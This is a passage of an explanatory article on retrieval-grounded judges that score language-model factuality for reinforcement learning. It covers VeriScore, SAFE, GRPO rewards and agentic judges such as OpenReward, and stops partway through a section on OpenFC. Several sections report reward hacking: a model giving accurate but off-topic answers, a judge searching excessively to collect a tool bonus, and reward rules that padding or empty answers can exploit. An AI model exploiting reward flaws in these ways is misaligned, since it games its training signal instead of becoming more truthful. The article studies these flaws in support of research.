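# Judges that search for evidence before they score: retrieval-grounded rewards for training language models

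## What is a search-grounded judge, and why use one to train a model?

A search-grounded judge is an automatic grader, usually built from one or more language models, that looks up evidence on the web or in a document collection before it scores text. Developers built the first ones to measure how often chatbots make false statements. Researchers soon began training models on the scores too, hoping that rewarding statements supported by the evidence would lead models to make fewer false ones.

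*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which someone asks a model for a biography of Yo-Yo Ma. The response gives his birthplace and year as Paris, 1951, describes him as a renowned flutist and names the violinist Lang Lang as a close collaborator. It reads well, but much of it is wrong. Ma is a cellist born in 1955, and Lang Lang is a pianist.

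A judge first splits this text into claims, which are single statements it can check separately, such as "Ma was born in 1951" and "Ma was born in Paris." It then fetches text from an evidence store, which is Wikipedia here but can also be the live web or a saved set of pages. A language model decides whether the fetched text supports each claim. The response's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported. If the judge extracted five claims and found support only for the birthplace, the biography would score 0.2.

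### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to update the model. The model being trained is called the policy, and the number it receives for a response is the reward. Training makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely.

A score of 0.6 means little by itself, because some subjects are harder than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this kind of training, therefore compares responses to the same prompt with one another. The policy writes several, the judge scores them all, and the algorithm measures each score against the group's average. For response $i$ in a group of $n$, the quantity that drives the update is

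$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Some versions leave out the division by the standard deviation. Suppose four biographies score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the update makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. If all four had scored 0.6, the policy would learn nothing from them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds no matter how many of the responses were wrong.

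For GRPO, it matters more that a judge puts responses in the right order than that it gets their absolute scores right. If the judge is too harsh by the same amount on every response to a prompt, the subtraction removes the error. But errors that differ from one response to the next can push the policy towards the worse biography.

Any reward of this kind is a stand-in for what the developers want, and enough training can raise the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from early experiments. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and highly accurate, but hardly any of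 it was about Wildes.

The usual brake is a KL penalty, a term that makes it costly for the policy to drift far from the model it started as. The full training objective is then

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a bad reward. It does nothing to make the reward better.

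GRPO is an online method, so the judge has to score fresh responses at every step. Tian and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), an offline method that needs less computation. Their starting model wrote ten biographies for each person, the judge scored each biography once, and the higher-scoring biography in every pair became the preferred example. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, minus any ties. DPO then trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred text relative to the other text in the pair, again measured against the starting model, without running the judge again. The drawback is that the pairs contain only the mistakes the model was making before training. If it starts making a new kind of mistake during training, the scores won't reflect it.

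### Writing without an answer key

Reinforcement learning has worked best on tasks with results that are easy to check. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run code to see whether it works.

Factual questions with short answers can work the same way, even when the model needs a search engine to answer them. Jayadas and colleagues trained a small model (0.8 billion parameters) on questions that require several linked facts. The model writes a query, pauses while a search tool returns passages from Wikipedia, then continues until it gives an answer. The reward measures how well that answer matches a reference answer in the dataset, by exact match or word overlap. In the best run, the average exact-match score over seven benchmarks rose from 0.092 to 0.352.

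A search-grounded judge differs from such a search agent, though both involve search and reward. In that experiment, the policy did all the searching, and the scoring needed no evidence. A policy that guessed the right answer, or found it on a terrible page, received the same reward as one that read a good source. With a search-grounded judge, the policy usually writes from memory, there is no reference answer, and the judge searches for evidence. Experiments on search agents mostly show how well a policy can learn to search, not how well a judge can check answers.

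A biography has no reference answer because thousands of different biographies would be acceptable. People can check one, but slowly. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid annotators about $4 to check each machine-written biography. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system that wrote them. Chen and colleagues set aside 4,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. At $4 a response and, say, eight responses per prompt, checking one pass through those prompts would cost $128,000.

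A language model that judges accuracy from memory can use only what it learned in its own training, which is likely to overlap heavily with what the policy learned. It may therefore accept a plausible but wrong date in the policy's answer. Min and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of this problem, from a test on fixed responses with no training involved. Annotators checked biographies from three systems against Wikipedia, and ChatGPT then judged the same claims twice, once from memory and once with retrieved Wikipedia passages.

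| System that wrote the biographies | Claims supported, according to human annotators | ChatGPT judging from memory | ChatGPT judging with Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI (searches before it writes) | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged biographies from memory, it overrated the accuracy of its own by 32 percentage points and InstructGPT's by 40. It was nearly right about those from PerplexityAI, the only one of the three systems that used search. As a result, it ranked PerplexityAI, the most accurate system, last. For training, this wrong ranking is a more serious problem than the inflated scores. When ChatGPT was given passages to read, it ranked the three systems correctly.

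These numbers fit the idea that judge and writer share false beliefs, but a judge that simply leans towards "true" would also overrate inaccurate text. Retrieval doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. Even with passages to read, a smaller judge based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model put ChatGPT's precision at 75.4%, 17 points too high. These models date from 2023, so the size of the gap is surely out of date, but the mechanism may still apply. Two years later, Chen and colleagues still considered a judge without retrieval inadequate for long factual answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model was trained on such a judge, the share of false claims in its long answers rose slightly. That judge scored overall quality, not facts alone.

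However, a model's memory can produce a useful reward, at least if one measures its consistency instead of asking for a verdict. Tian and colleagues also tried a reward that uses no outside text. For each claim, they had a language model answer the matching question (where was Ma born?) 20 times and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. For a Llama-2 model writing biographies, factual precision rose from 70.1% to 84.6% with this memory-based score and to 89.5% with the Wikipedia-based one.

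The two versions differed more in the number of correct claims per biography, which fell from 12.2 to 11.3 with the memory-based score and rose to 17.1 with Wikipedia. The comparison somewhat favours Wikipedia, because the same kind of check provided both its training signal and the final measurement. Human raters confirmed a large gain for the Wikipedia version on the older Llama-1 model, from 58.2% to 84.6% of facts correct.

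### Where the idea came from

In the earliest systems, the model being trained gathered the evidence and people judged its answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser connected to Bing. The model could save passages as references while it browsed, and human labellers then compared pairs of answers with the references attached. The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons and used most of them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a labeller would prefer. The references meant that labellers didn't have to research every question themselves. But Nakano and colleagues pointed out that this procedure rewards a model for choosing references that labellers will find convincing, whether or not those references represent the evidence fairly.

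Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, gave the policy a little less freedom. Their system, GopherCite, sent the user's question to Google unchanged, and the policy had to back its answer with a word-for-word quote from one of the results. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quote was enough to show it was true. GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of questions from one filtered set. But on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions built around popular misconceptions, it could find quotes that supported false answers, and Menick and colleagues concluded that a supported claim is not always true.

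FActScore moved the search to the grader, which retrieves passages for each claim and checks the claim against them, so the model under test supplies no references. Min and colleagues count a claim as supported relative to a chosen source, which the user has to trust. They also assume that the source does not contradict itself and that all claims matter equally. These assumptions fit biographies checked against Wikipedia fairly well, but they don't fit contested questions. Factual precision also ignores omissions, so a model can score well by writing very little.

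FActScore was an evaluation tool, and Tian and colleagues turned its scores into training data within months. At about the same time, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) observed in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* that human labellers use a search engine or a calculator when a question is hard, while an ordinary reward model can use only the information in its weights. Their system, Themis, is a reward model that can call such tools before it gives a score.

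SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google Search instead of the single Wikipedia article that FActScore uses. It splits a response into claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone ("the film" becomes the film's title), and drops those that seem irrelevant. It then writes search queries, five per claim by default, and uses the results to reach a verdict. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) compared SAFE's verdicts with those of three human annotators who had full access to the internet. On 786 claims from biographies, SAFE agreed with the annotators' majority vote 84.5% of the time, against 70.0% for FActScore. Much of FActScore's shortfall came from true claims that the subject's Wikipedia page didn't mention.

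Zhao and colleagues had some reason to show SAFE's weaknesses, because they were presenting a rival method, which scored 89.3%. But they did compare SAFE directly with people who could consult any source. Their comparison covers only biographies, which are among the easiest texts to check. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) make the same criticism of SAFE's original evaluation in *VeriScore*.

A judge whose verdicts are correct 84.5% of the time would get about four or five wrong in a biography with 30 claims, so a difference of one or two supported claims between two responses could easily be noise. Random errors tend to average out over many prompts, but errors that always favour the same kind of claim do not, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

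SAFE was also far too slow for online training. Run one step at a time, it took about 28 minutes and cost about $0.49 per response. VeriScore, which Song and colleagues built as an alternative, originally took about two minutes per response. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues cut that to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, making the judge practical for online training.

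These systems differ in speed and in whether the judge, the policy or the builder of the dataset chooses the evidence. SAFE's judge writes its own search queries. VeriScore uses each claim as the query, so the search uses words that the policy wrote. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues saved up to ten web pages for each prompt before training began, and the judge could consult only those pages. The same false claim might therefore fail under one of these arrangements and pass under another.

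## How does the judge turn a response into a number?

Most search-grounded judges score a response in five steps. They extract its claims, turn each claim into a search query, retrieve passages, label the claim by comparing it with those passages, and combine the labels into a score. VeriScore is a useful example because much of the training research uses it or a method modelled on it.

### From sentences to labels

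VeriScore goes through a response one sentence at a time. A language model receives the sentence, up to three sentences before it, one after it and the user's question, and lists the claims that the sentence makes. The model uses the surrounding text to replace words like "he" or "the museum" with names, so that each claim makes sense on its own as a search query. VeriScore defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state, together with the details of time, place or relation that identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is therefore one claim, including the date and place. The model leaves out opinions, advice, hypotheticals and fiction. GPT-4's continuations of passages from nonfiction books contained about 2.3 claims per sentence, compared with 0.03 in its short stories.

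The extractor affects the score because it determines how many claims there are to count. An example in VeriScore's instructions extracts five claims from one sentence about the sweet potato's large, starchy, sweet-tasting, tuberous roots and their use as a vegetable. A few safe adjectives can therefore add several supported claims to a response's count. SAFE splits text even more finely. It turned one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

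Three annotators compared claim lists from the two systems and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. Song and colleagues had asked them to favour lists without uncheckable content, and VeriScore was built to produce such lists. The result is good evidence that VeriScore's lists contain fewer uncheckable claims, but it doesn't show that its final verdicts are more accurate.

Next, VeriScore uses the unchanged claim as a Google Search query. The judge sees the title, link and snippet (the short excerpt Google shows under each link) for up to ten results, but never opens the pages. In a hand-labelled sample, the first result helped settle a claim 35.6% of the time and the tenth 13.3%.

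To see how much the judge misses by reading only snippets, Song and colleagues rechecked 15 claims that the snippets had left open. Opening the full page confirmed only one of them, through a notice at the bottom saying that Google maintains the Angular software framework. Two claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed group of archaeologists on a hot summer afternoon. For the other 12, further searching found only weak evidence against a single claim. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that opening the pages would not have settled most of the open cases.

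A language model then labels the claim. A claim is supported if the search results support every part of it and none conflicts with any part. It is contradicted if some part conflicts with a result and no other result supports that part. All other claims are inconclusive, either because some part has no evidence for or against it or because the results disagree. For example, if the policy wrote that Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in Texas, the whole claim would be contradicted if the results gave a different location and none supported Texas, even if they supported everything else.

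Human annotators applied these definitions to 320 claims from model responses on a range of subjects:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: no evidence on some part | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive: results disagree | 7 | 2.2% |

Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single label, "unsupported", because contradictions were rare. Only one in sixteen claims under that label was contradicted.

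In training, the policy loses as much reward for a true claim that no snippet mentions as for a false one. This matters more than it does when ranking models on a benchmark, where it has little effect as long as unprovable claims are about equally common in all of them. For example, VeriScore marked as unsupported a claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. That label doesn't show whether the claim is true or false.

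The labelling model also makes mistakes. Song and colleagues compared several models with the human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o, which they chose to produce training data, scored 0.84 on supported claims but only 0.73 on unsupported ones, which are supposed to lower the policy's reward.

### From labels to a reward

Let $T$ be the number of claims in a response, $F$ the number supported and $X$ the number contradicted. The simplest reward is factual precision:

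$$R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{F}{T}$$

Since precision ignores omissions, the published VeriScore metric also measures how much a response contains. It divides $F$, the number of supported claims, by a target $K$, caps the result at 1, and takes the harmonic mean of that number and precision. $K$ is the median number of claims the tested models produced for that kind of prompt, which was 26 for biographies. A biography with six supported claims out of eight would get 0.35, mostly because it is short.

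Xilun Chen and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, considered $K$ too arbitrary and used the raw counts instead. Their reward for a response $y$ is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a response contains no claims. The middle term rewards detail, but its logarithm makes each additional supported claim add less than the one before. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the response better than a reference response, and adds nothing otherwise. It is meant to discourage answers that are accurate but off-topic, such as the lecture on immigration law in reply to a question about Leon Wildes.

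The model as it was before training both writes the reference response and judges quality. A single prompt tells it to answer the question and then compare its answer with the policy's. A response that doesn't put its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections gets −1, regardless of content. VeriScore checks only the answer, so false statements in the reasoning don't directly lower the reward.

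The extra 1 in the denominator also makes the reward favour longer accurate answers, even when $\lambda$ is zero, as it was for the main model in the paper. A response whose only claim is supported gets 1/2 from the first term, while one with nine supported claims out of nine gets 9/10. A variant used $\lambda = 0.01$, and both models used $\mu = 0.1$.

These rewards are support-based: a claim earns credit only if the judge finds evidence for it. A contradiction-based reward treats a claim as acceptable until the judge finds evidence against it. One version is the share of claims that are not contradicted:

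$$R_{\text{share}} = \frac{T - X}{T}$$

Tong Chen and colleagues tried this as a variant in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their main proposal, Binary RAR, gives a single verdict on the whole response:

$$R_{\text{binary}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Binary RAR, the judge retrieves the eight chunks of text most relevant to the response from pages saved before training. A language model then compares the whole response with these chunks in one pass, without extracting claims. This let the judge process two to four times as many responses as VeriScore in the same time, depending on their length.

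### One response under four rules

Suppose a biography of Yo-Yo Ma contains eight claims. The search results support six, contradict one (that he was born in 1951), and don't mention the other (that he kept his first cello under his bed). The table gives the reward for this biography, for a version without the wrong birth year, and for a version that also drops the cello claim. For the three-part reward, suppose that $\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$, the logarithm is natural, and the quality judge prefers the biography each time.

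| Reward | All eight claims | Without the birth year | Without the birth year and the cello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Precision, detail and preference | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Share not contradicted | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| Binary RAR | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four rules reward removing the wrong birth year, but by very different amounts. Binary RAR moves from its lowest value to its highest, while the others rise by between 0.08 and 0.13. Both support-based rules also reward removing the cello claim, even if it is true, whereas the contradiction-based rules don't penalize keeping it, even if the policy made it up.

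In the three-part reward for the full biography, precision contributes 0.67, detail 0.02 and preference 0.10. Losing the preference bonus would therefore lower the reward slightly more than including the wrong birth year, which lowers it by 0.08. A seventh supported claim would add about 0.001 through the logarithmic detail term, and most of its value would come from the precision term.

The rules also differ in when it pays to add a claim. Suppose the policy could add a ninth claim, and let $p$ be the probability that the judge would find support for it. Expected precision rises if

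$$\frac{F+p}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{F}{T}$$

For the full biography, the claim needs more than a 75% chance of support. With the extra 1 in the denominator, the threshold falls to $F/(T+1)$, or 67%, so slightly riskier claims can still raise the expected score. In both cases the threshold rises as the rest of the response becomes more accurate. The policy doesn't have to calculate the threshold, because responses that include claims above it score higher on average, and training makes those responses more likely.

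The share-not-contradicted rule favors claims for which the judge is unlikely to find a contradiction, especially claims that can't be checked. Adding ten claims on which the web has no information would raise the biography's score from 0.875 to 0.94 but lower its precision from 0.75 to 0.33.

With Binary RAR, an extra claim can lower the reward but never raise it. Padding therefore doesn't help, but an answer that says almost nothing is very safe. The reward has no term for detail or relevance, so the KL penalty has to keep the policy from giving empty answers. Tong Chen and colleagues saw overly short responses when they set that penalty too low.

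### What it costs to check every claim

In 2024, Song and colleagues spent $1,038 using commercial models to evaluate 400 responses, or about $2.60 each. They then fine-tuned smaller open models to extract and label claims, which removed most of that expense, but extracting the claims from 400 responses still took about four hours on a single graphics processor.

The training run in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* produced about 16,000 responses for the judge to score, four for each prompt. Checking them one after another would take 22 days at the original two minutes each, but less than a day at five seconds each.

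Xilun Chen and colleagues achieved this without dropping any steps. Their version sends all the sentences of a response to the extractor together, starts new searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish, and labels all the claims in one batch. The original handled sentences, searches and claims largely one by one. The speed required a lot of hardware, with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model doing the extraction and labelling on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, while the training itself used 40.

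Parallel calls make the searches faster but not fewer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, measured the load on 50 responses, giving each method models of about the same size and running everything on two H100s. They compared FActScore and VeriScore with their own reward, which does its searching before training begins:

| Reward | Searches per response | Seconds, one call at a time | Seconds, in parallel | Input tokens per response |
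|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | 198 | 10.6 | 56,000 |
| VeriScore | 33 | 235 | 10.9 | 336,000 |
| Prepared checklist | 0 | 57 | 2.0 | 1,500 |

VeriScore used over 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) per claim because each labelling call has to include the search results. At 33 searches per response, a run with 16,000 responses would need roughly half a million searches. Li and colleagues note that search services limit how many requests a user can make and sometimes respond slowly, and that one late reward can hold up a whole training step.

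The timings come from the checklist's developers, but they aren't unduly favorable to it. Running VeriScore in parallel made it about 21 times faster, and replacing it with the checklist made scoring about five times faster again. A developer who wants to keep live search can therefore get most of the speed-up. The checklist still saves a lot of time over a whole training run. In Li and colleagues' experiments, computing rewards took 127 seconds per training step with the checklist and 1,056 seconds with FActScore.

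### Searching in advance

Li and colleagues built their checklists from claims the starting model could already generate. The model answered each prompt eight times, and a second model extracted the claims. A larger model then checked every claim against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, became the checklist for that prompt. Checklists for the 14-billion-parameter model had 11 items on average.

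During training, a small verifier compares the response with the list and marks each item as consistent, contradictory or missing. Two scores follow from these counts:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent} + \text{contradictory} + \text{missing}} \qquad R_{\text{list precision}} = \frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent} + \text{contradictory}}$$

Suppose the checklist for Yo-Yo Ma has ten items, and the biography matches five, contradicts one and omits four. Its recall is 5/10, or 0.5, and its precision on the list is 5/6, or 0.83. A checklist can reveal which important facts are missing, provided they are on the list, while VeriScore can only count what a response contains.

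The cello claim isn't on the list, so a separate "truthfulness" model scores it. Li and colleagues trained this model on claims that Wikipedia had supported or refuted, and it estimates how likely a claim is to be true without retrieving evidence. The reward uses its average score over all the claims in the response, including those on the list. In the best-performing setting, this average carried half the weight of the factual reward, and recall and list precision carried a quarter each. Separate terms covered general quality, length and format.

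With this arrangement, no search checks new kinds of claims that the policy starts making during training, so their reward depends on what the truthfulness model has already learned. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the 14-billion-parameter version was right 83.5% of the time. Li and colleagues also excluded from its training data the claims that Wikipedia couldn't settle. These made up about 17% of the claims extracted for that model, while refuted claims made up only 4%. The model would still score unsettled claims, such as the cello claim.

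The checklist also can't reward a true fact that the starting model didn't mention in any of its eight attempts. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express what it already knows rather than learn new facts. They acknowledge that the starting model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and they rely on the Wikipedia check to correct some of the errors. But Wikipedia has gaps and mistakes too, and a copy from July 2025 will go out of date.

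Preparing the checklists and training the supporting models took about 20 hours. Compared with using the FActScore reward, training saves that much time after about 78 steps. Li and colleagues describe the results of this preparation as permanently reusable, even across model sizes and tasks, but that seems overstated. Each checklist belongs to one prompt, so new prompts need new checklists, and the researchers prepared a separate set for each of their three model sizes. Binary RAR also avoids live searches during training by using saved pages, but its judge still compares every new response with written evidence.

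## Do judges that plan their own searches judge better?

VeriScore searches once for every claim, however obvious, and never tries another query if the first finds nothing. A judge that plans its own searches decides at each step whether to look something up, what to look for and when to stop. In principle, it could skip searches for obvious claims and find evidence that a single query misses.

Themis, a reward model that Li and colleagues built in 2023, was an early attempt at a judge that plans its own searches. Given a question and an answer, it writes out whether it needs a tool, then calls the tool and receives its output. It can repeat these steps before writing a rationale that summarizes what it found. A final layer of the network then turns all of this text into a score. Li and colleagues trained Themis to imitate tool-use transcripts written largely by GPT-4 and to give the better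 of two answers the higher score.

With seven tools available, Themis picked the better answer in 93.3% of test pairs, against 75.6% for the same base model without tools. The largest gains came from tools whose output nearly answers the question. Accuracy rose from 34% to 91% on translation and from 84% to 100% on questions about the weather. On questions that needed Google, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 64.9%. A version trained only on Google questions improved from 65.1% to 76.1%, so search can help. But a judge has to choose and interpret search results, which is harder than reading a temperature from a weather tool.

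### Checking only where two answers differ

DPO requires only a judgment of which of two answers is better, so a judge can ignore whatever they agree on. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to reduce the number of searches. Its system, RewardAgent, has a language model look for contradictions between the two answers, write a query for each, gather evidence and score both answers for accuracy. If two biographies of Yo-Yo Ma agree that he was born in Paris but one gives the year as 1951 and the other as 1955, RewardAgent looks up only the year.

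A router first reads the user's request and decides which checks it calls for. Besides facts, the system can check constraints such as length, by writing and running a short program. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences, $A_x$ is the set of checks the router chose, and $a_i$ is the result of each check. Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1.

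If both answers contain the same false claim, the agent can skip it without changing which answer is better. But the agent can also miss a false claim that only one answer makes, because it is instructed to look for contradictions between the answers. For example, if one biography says that Ma kept his first cello under his bed and the other doesn't mention it, the two don't contradict each other, so the agent may not check the claim. The queries also depend on what the policy wrote, which could bias them.

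Peng and colleagues tested the agent with evidence from Google and with evidence from the language model's own memory. Overall accuracy on three sets of answer pairs was slightly lower with Google: 70.3% against 72.5% with memory when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, and 62.5% against 63.2% when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did. Some of this difference is probably noise, since accuracy on one subset of 47 pairs moved by more than ten points. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results misled the agent. In Min and colleagues' test, where retrieval did correct the ranking, the passages came from Wikipedia and the subjects were people with their own articles. A Google search on an arbitrary question may not return relevant evidence.

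The step-by-step procedure made a much bigger difference. When Peng and colleagues replaced the fact-checking steps with a single direct score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on one set of chat answers fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. In that comparison, the full procedure used the model's own knowledge instead of search, so most of the improvement came from finding the disagreement and examining it separately.

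### Training the judge to search

Peng and colleagues told their judge how to proceed, whereas *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a judge how to do so. OpenReward is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads a question and two long answers. It can pause its reasoning to search Wikipedia, arXiv (a collection of scientific papers) or PubMed (a collection of medical papers), read the results, and search again before it chooses an answer. It is instructed to stop searching after two failed searches, but it must still choose.

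In this training, GRPO updates the judge itself. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \text{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\cdot\lambda\cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

$R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if the judge chose the right answer and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if it used a suitable tool, such as arXiv for a research question. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct choice earns 1.5 with the right tool and 1 without it, and a wrong choice earns 0. The tool term doesn't measure whether the search results affected the choice.

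Both parts of this design mattered. Without the tool bonus, the judge answered directly instead of searching and became less accurate. A judge trained by reinforcement learning can also hack its reward, just as a policy can. When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus even for wrong choices, the judge searched far too much, because searching was rewarded in itself.

The training needed thousands of pairs with a known better answer, and Hu and colleagues produced them without human labels. They had a language model write a question that a given document answers, then answer it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. They made 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs this way. The table shows how often several judges picked the "better" answer in the test pairs.

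| Judge | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no tools | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, no tools | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| RM-R1 (7B), no tools | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| RM-R1 trained on the same pairs, no tools | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenReward (7B) | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

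### Did it learn to verify?

OpenReward, a 7-billion-parameter model, beat GPT-4o with search by 28 points, a surprisingly large margin. It may have learned to check facts, but it may also have learned to tell which answer came from a model that had the document.

In the medical column, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose the answer written without the document two times out of three. Either those answers had some consistent feature that led it to choose them, or many of them were better and the labels are wrong. In both cases, a judge could score well without checking anything. Reversing all of DeepSeek's medical verdicts would give 67%, slightly more than RM-R1 scored after training on the pairs.

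Some clues are obvious. Hu and colleagues print a sample pair that answers a question about a method for classifying French literary texts. One answer opens with a disclaimer that the provided information doesn't discuss the topic and that what follows relies on the writer's own knowledge. The other names the competition the task came from. A reader can guess which writer had the document without looking anything up. One example doesn't show how common such giveaways are, but RM-R1's 68% shows that a judge can learn to beat chance on these pairs without searching.

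Search accounts for much of the remaining gap, though the two judges also started from different models and had different training. But searching may be unusually easy on these pairs, because the documents came from the same kinds of sources that OpenReward can search. If it finds the original document or a similar one, it only has to check which answer follows the text more closely. That comparison will help less when a policy has written both answers from memory, because neither will follow a document and no document may settle the question.

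The best evidence that OpenReward learned something more general comes from pairs that other researchers built. It agreed with the labels on 79.4% of pairs in PandaLM and 77.7% in RewardBench, two collections of general preference judgements. RM-R1 scored 72.7% and 68.3%. But RRM-7B, another judge without tools, averaged 78.1% on the two sets, close to OpenReward's 78.5%. RRM-7B did need about 15 times as much training data. The labels in these collections also reflect clarity, helpfulness and style, so a judge can score well without careful fact-checking.

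Hu and colleagues' showcase example shows the same problem. Asked to compare two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture, OpenReward searched Wikipedia and found text about Slavic influences that fitted one answer. It then chose that answer, mainly because it was more detailed. The search seems to have contributed little to this choice, which matched the label.

### Pairs with planted errors

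*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) uses a better test. GPT-4o mini answered 100 factual questions twice each under the same conditions, and the researchers then changed one to three names, dates or numbers in one of the two answers. Style therefore reveals little about which answer was altered, and the label depends on the facts.

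Their judge first uses a language model to pick tools that suit each answer. The fact-checking tool is a version of SAFE that runs up to three searches for each fact. Two other tools run code to check programs and calculations. A language model then compares the answers, using the tools' results. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides instead.

With a simple prompt asking for the better answer, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time, and adding the tools raised this to 81%. But when the prompt told the judge to write its own answer first, it was right 78% of the time without tools. Adding tools then raised this to 80%, a difference of about two of the 100 pairs. A better prompt therefore gave most of the apparent benefit of web search, at least for errors that GPT-4o could catch from memory. The test questions covered well-known subjects such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and search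 might help more with obscure ones.

Results on other tasks were mixed:

- On hard programming problems, the more elaborate judge rose from 38% to 72%. Without tools it had mostly preferred GPT-4's failed programs to correct human ones.
- On easy programming problems, where judges were already above 97%, accuracy fell by up to nine points.
- On one set of hard maths problems, the elaborate prompt without tools beat every version with them. On another, tools raised it from 88% to 93%.
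- On general chat and safety questions, accuracy fell by at most two points, largely because the system left 74% of these cases to the ordinary judge.

Findeis and colleagues also looked at 30 of the general cases that the system got wrong after using a tool. In nine of them, it had picked the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one when it should have chosen the refusal.

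Giving the judge more freedom didn't help. GPT-4o with search and code tools but without the fixed sequence of steps did no better than GPT-4o without tools, and often failed to give a readable verdict. Early prototypes that left more of the planning to the model were also unreliable. Findeis and colleagues ran Themis on their data, where it scored between 48% and 49.5%, no better than chance, though they couldn't rule out a fault in their setup. These results come from models from 2024 or earlier that had little or no training in this kind of search, so they may not apply to newer ones.

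Findeis and colleagues describe the extra computation only in general terms, as a trade-off against accuracy. If two answers contain 20 facts each, comparing them at three searches per fact takes 120 searches, plus one model call to rewrite each fact and another to judge it, while the elaborate prompt needs a single call.

### A trained fact-checker

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model of the same name to plan searches for single claims. The model can search Google, open a page or stop, and it labels the claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence. The researchers blocked fact-checking sites and any page published after the claim to keep the model from copying a professional fact-checker's verdict.

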